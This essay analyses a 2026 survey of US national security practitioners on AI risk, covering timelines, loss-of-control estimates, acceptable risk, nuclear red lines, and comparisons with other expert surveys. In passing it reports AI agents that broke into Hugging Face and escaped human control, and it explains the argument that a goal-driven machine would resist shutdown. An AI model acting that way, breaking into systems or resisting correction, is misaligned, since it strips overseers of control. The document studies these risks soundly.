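The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked people to suggest others, and collected answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took up to 50 minutes, and 111 people completed it, 16 of them in an interview. The institute offered each respondent $150 and kept their answers confidential.

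Eighty-seven percent of the respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Only about 45 had served in the Pentagon, and more of them named technology or technology policy as their expertise (55 percent) than defense (35 percent). The survey therefore mostly covers people who make or advise on policy, and its results may be a poor guide to the views of ordinary officers.

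The institute acknowledges that its sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important issue. Of the respondents, 85 percent already worked on AI's risks or opportunities. All respondents were in the United States, everyone saw the answer options in the same order, and those interviewed may have given more respectable answers than they would have alone. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, funded the survey and was a partner in it.

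The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili is sure the summer's incidents would have changed the results.

### What they expect

Respondents chose the three greatest threats that AI poses to national security. The most common choice, at 72 percent, was misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third with 39 percent each. The gradual loss of agency is close to what alignment researchers worry about, and more respondents chose it than I would have guessed from the public writing of defense officials.

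The top concern about military use was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what commanders can handle. Scharre raised the same concern earlier when he warned of a "flash war".

The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain (AGI) by 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never arrive. These forecasts deserve some caution. The institute asked for the years by which AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, and 19 of the 111 respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as an earlier year for a 90 percent chance than for a 50 percent chance. Two of the 19 had evidently just swapped the labels.

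Smaller groups answered questions in their own fields:

- Of 42 respondents on cybersecurity, 88 percent expected AI to improve defense a great deal, but 57 percent still expected it to favor attackers. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its limits in cyberspace.
- Of 42 on nuclear weapons, half were concerned about putting AI into nuclear command and control, and 21 percent were positive. They feared a false warning more than sabotage.
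- Of 25 on chemical and biological weapons, 33 percent thought AI already made bioweapons meaningfully more likely, and another 37 percent thought it would within three years.

### What "outside human control" might mean

In the most quoted result, the median respondent put the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters at both ends. In total, 87 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more.

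The institute has described this result in ways that don't match the data. Its press release said that "33% expected that scenario," which misstates a probability as a share of respondents. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch event, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control. At least half of them gave it a one in three chance or less.

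A harder problem is knowing what respondents had in mind, because the published report paraphrases the questions without printing them. It describes this one as being about AI that "operates outside human control", while the press release adds "with no way to regain it", which is a very different event. The agents that broke into Hugging Face operated outside human control for a while, so under the report's looser wording the prediction had already come true.

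*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control: a deviation from what people intended, a "bounded" loss that people can still contain or reverse with great difficulty, and a "strict" loss that they cannot. A respondent could have meant any of these, or the slow ceding of agency that 39 percent ranked among the top threats, in which people could take back control but never do.

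Suppose every respondent believed there was an 80 percent chance that some AI would temporarily escape control and a 15 percent chance that people would permanently lose control. If half of them gave the first estimate and half gave the second, the survey would show a deep division even though they all agreed. I doubt this explains all of the spread, but it would produce clusters at both ends, as in the actual results.

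Their other answers suggest that many had something milder than a takeover in mind. Only 26 percent gave a probability of 10 percent or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and most gave less than 5 percent. A majority put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next 50 years below 1 percent. Someone who gives 33 percent to loss of control and 3 percent to catastrophe must think that at least ten in eleven losses of control would not kill that many people. An alignment researcher who pictures a superintelligence that nobody can switch off would find that very optimistic.

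### The risk they would accept

The institute also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 percent of respondents, set the limit below a 1 percent risk. Twenty-six percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including 12 percent of respondents who would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. About a quarter said they were too uncertain to name a number.

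It then compared each person's limit with the same person's estimate. The estimate equaled or exceeded the limit in 61 percent of cases, and the press release led with this result as the view of "a majority of national security experts." But only 56 people had given a concrete answer to both questions, so the 61 percent is 34 people, or 31 percent of the full sample. Respondents chose from ranges, and nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so we can't tell which was higher. The other 25 clearly thought the risk was too high.

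Even those 25 might not want the United States to hold back. Suppose a former official puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if the United States races ahead and at 8 percent if it holds back, because China and others would carry on. If she would accept 5 percent, the survey counts her among the people whose estimate exceeds their limit, but holding back would not bring the risk under that limit either. Her decision depends on whether the benefits of leading are worth two extra percentage points of risk, which the institute didn't ask about.

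The limits themselves are hard to interpret, because the catastrophe in question had a minimum size but no maximum. A 1 percent chance of exactly 10 million deaths by 2050 averages out to about half a death a year per million people worldwide, far below Starr's ceiling of 100 for nuclear plants. A 1 percent chance of human extinction averages out to more than 400, far above it. Two respondents who both chose "below 1 percent" may therefore tolerate very different amounts of harm. (Regulators also tend to be stricter about one accident that kills thousands than about thousands of accidents that kill one person each, so the average isn't the whole story.)

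### Red lines

Respondents agreed much more about which uses of AI should be off limits:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
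| No lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The two least popular red lines are close to the two limits that Anthropic refused to give up in its dispute with the Pentagon. Most of these practitioners still supported each one, so Anthropic's position was common among them, though more contested than a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. Congress has so far also gone further on the nuclear ban. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. By then, members had introduced several bills to write Anthropic's limits into law.

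Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. The institute also reports that more than a third found the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning," and that no one gave that rating to any other diplomatic risk on the list. That pattern is strange for 111 people, and I suspect an error in the questionnaire or the coding.

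### AI researchers and forecasters

In the most recent survey of AI researchers, more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Among the security practitioners, 32 percent leaned toward safety over speed. These figures do not establish that the researchers are more worried, because the practitioners could choose a "balanced" answer, and 38 percent of them did. The researchers' survey also came out in November, after a summer in which AI agents escaped.

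In July, experts in another study put the chance that AI would do something "catastrophic" within five years at 20 percent, according to the International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026). The study's example of a catastrophe was a million deaths, which is more likely than the ten million in the security survey, though the much shorter period lowers the probability. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 20 percent in five years would grow to about two-thirds by 2050, so these experts seem more pessimistic than the security practitioners, unless they counted many lesser harms as catastrophic.

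Safety researchers answered a small survey in February 2026, before a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. The median estimate among 59 attendees was a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Their median date for AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033, a year later than the security practitioners' date. The two communities therefore seem to expect powerful AI at about the same time, although their definitions differ.

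These attendees also wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, and very slightly less on AI systems seizing it themselves. The preference for less work on AI systems seizing power came almost entirely from those who expected AGI later. Some of the people best known for worrying about misaligned AI apparently now think their colleagues pay too little attention to human adversaries.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who presumably know more about the latest systems and also have more reason to believe in them. The security survey had no equivalent question.

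*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), an earlier survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This resembles the division between seeing superintelligence as a weapon and seeing it as an actor, so that division also exists within the AI field. Only 21 percent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence," the term for Bostrom's argument about why a machine with almost any goal would resist shutdown. The least concerned experts tended to know the least about such ideas, which could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people go and learn them.

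University College London ran the largest of these surveys in the summer of 2024, with more than 4,200 researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9 percent saw more risks than benefits. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most.

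That 3 percent doesn't conflict with a well-known 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, though people sometimes cite it against the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2,778 researchers polled gave a median estimate of 5 percent, and a mean of 16.2 percent, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." A researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

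According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was among roughly 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective. If other skeptics also declined, the survey's estimates of risk are too high.

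The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause such an outcome, so this estimate should have been no higher than the 5 percent median for the broader question. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

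"Superforecasters," people with strong records of predicting world events, have been less worried than AI experts. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute, which later advised on the security survey, ran a forecasting tournament with both groups. The AI experts gave a median chance of 12 percent that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave about 2 percent.

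| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security practitioners, 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33% |
| Security practitioners, 2026 | AI kills more than 10 million people | 2050 | 26% of them gave 10% or more |
| Experts in the July 2026 study | AI catastrophe, such as a million deaths | Five years | 20% |
| Existential risk specialists, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | Median 25% |
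| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2100 | Median about 2% |

No two rows report answers to the same question. Comparing the 33 percent with the 5 percent would be the most misleading, because it might suggest that security practitioners are more than six times as worried as AI researchers. AI researchers may be the more worried group about extinction, since most of the security practitioners put its probability below 1 percent. But the practitioners were asked only about the next 50 years and had no option for disempowerment, so this is a guess. The dates for AGI are the easiest answers to compare, at least among people asked in the same year.

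### Officers and AI professionals

Other surveys measured trust or willingness to cooperate instead of probabilities. Lushenko's survey of war-college officers presented hypothetical cases that varied in whether the decision was tactical or strategic and whether a person or a machine oversaw the system. Some officers supported adopting systems they didn't trust, which makes sense if they expect rivals to adopt the same technology. An officer's support for military AI is therefore weak evidence of how safe the officer thinks it is.

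In a survey published in 2020, CSET asked 160 AI professionals in American industry about their views of the military. Roughly three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. Respondents were more willing to help with humanitarian work than with fighting. The common picture of a technology industry that refuses to work with the Pentagon was therefore exaggerated at the time. However, the survey is old and predates the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

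### Why official strategy is bolder

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put the risk of moving slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment." Only slightly more of the practitioners leaned toward safety (32 percent) than toward speed (29 percent). They shared many of Hegseth's complaints, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." The gap they named most often in American defenses was slow response to AI threats, and they blamed procurement in about a quarter of their comments on what holds back military AI.

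The two communities disagree more sharply about testing. About three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risks, a larger share than for any other measure, and several complained that the government cannot check AI systems for itself. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. Only 10 percent of respondents would prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, while the Pentagon is developing agents to manage battles.

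One explanation is that the institute reached an unusually worried group. Selection can greatly affect such estimates. When organizers asked the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk a version of the 2023 extinction question, the average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. Selection probably raised the security practitioners' estimates of catastrophe as well. I doubt it explains their views on testing or nuclear weapons, since Pentagon policy has supported testing and human control of nuclear decisions for years.

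Officials also have reasons not to speak publicly. According to the institute, respondents supported mandatory regulation anonymously but have not broadly called for it in public. That account overstates their agreement. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93 percent wanted some kind of standard, but only 26 percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but two of those companies had endorsed the letter, and no department has offered its staff similar protection. Bureaucratic incentives can also favor delay. One respondent described a military with almost no tolerance for "programmatic failure." A manager in that system might delay a useful tool for years to protect their career, yet never mention the risk of a global catastrophe, for which nobody would blame them.

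I think politics best explains the strategy itself. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework, which the Trump administration rescinded 20 months later, would have fit most of these respondents' answers fairly well. Thousands of career officials are unlikely to have changed their views that much in that time, but different people were signing the documents. Still, earlier administrations also wanted the military to adopt AI quickly, so the change was in how much caution administrations attached to that goal.

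The survey could test this explanation because it included both serving and former officials. If the former officials mostly served under Biden, some of the difference between the survey and the strategy is a difference between two administrations. If serving officials gave the same answers as former ones, the strategy has less support among the people who have to carry it out. The institute did not publish a comparison of the two groups, but it has invited other researchers to analyze its data.
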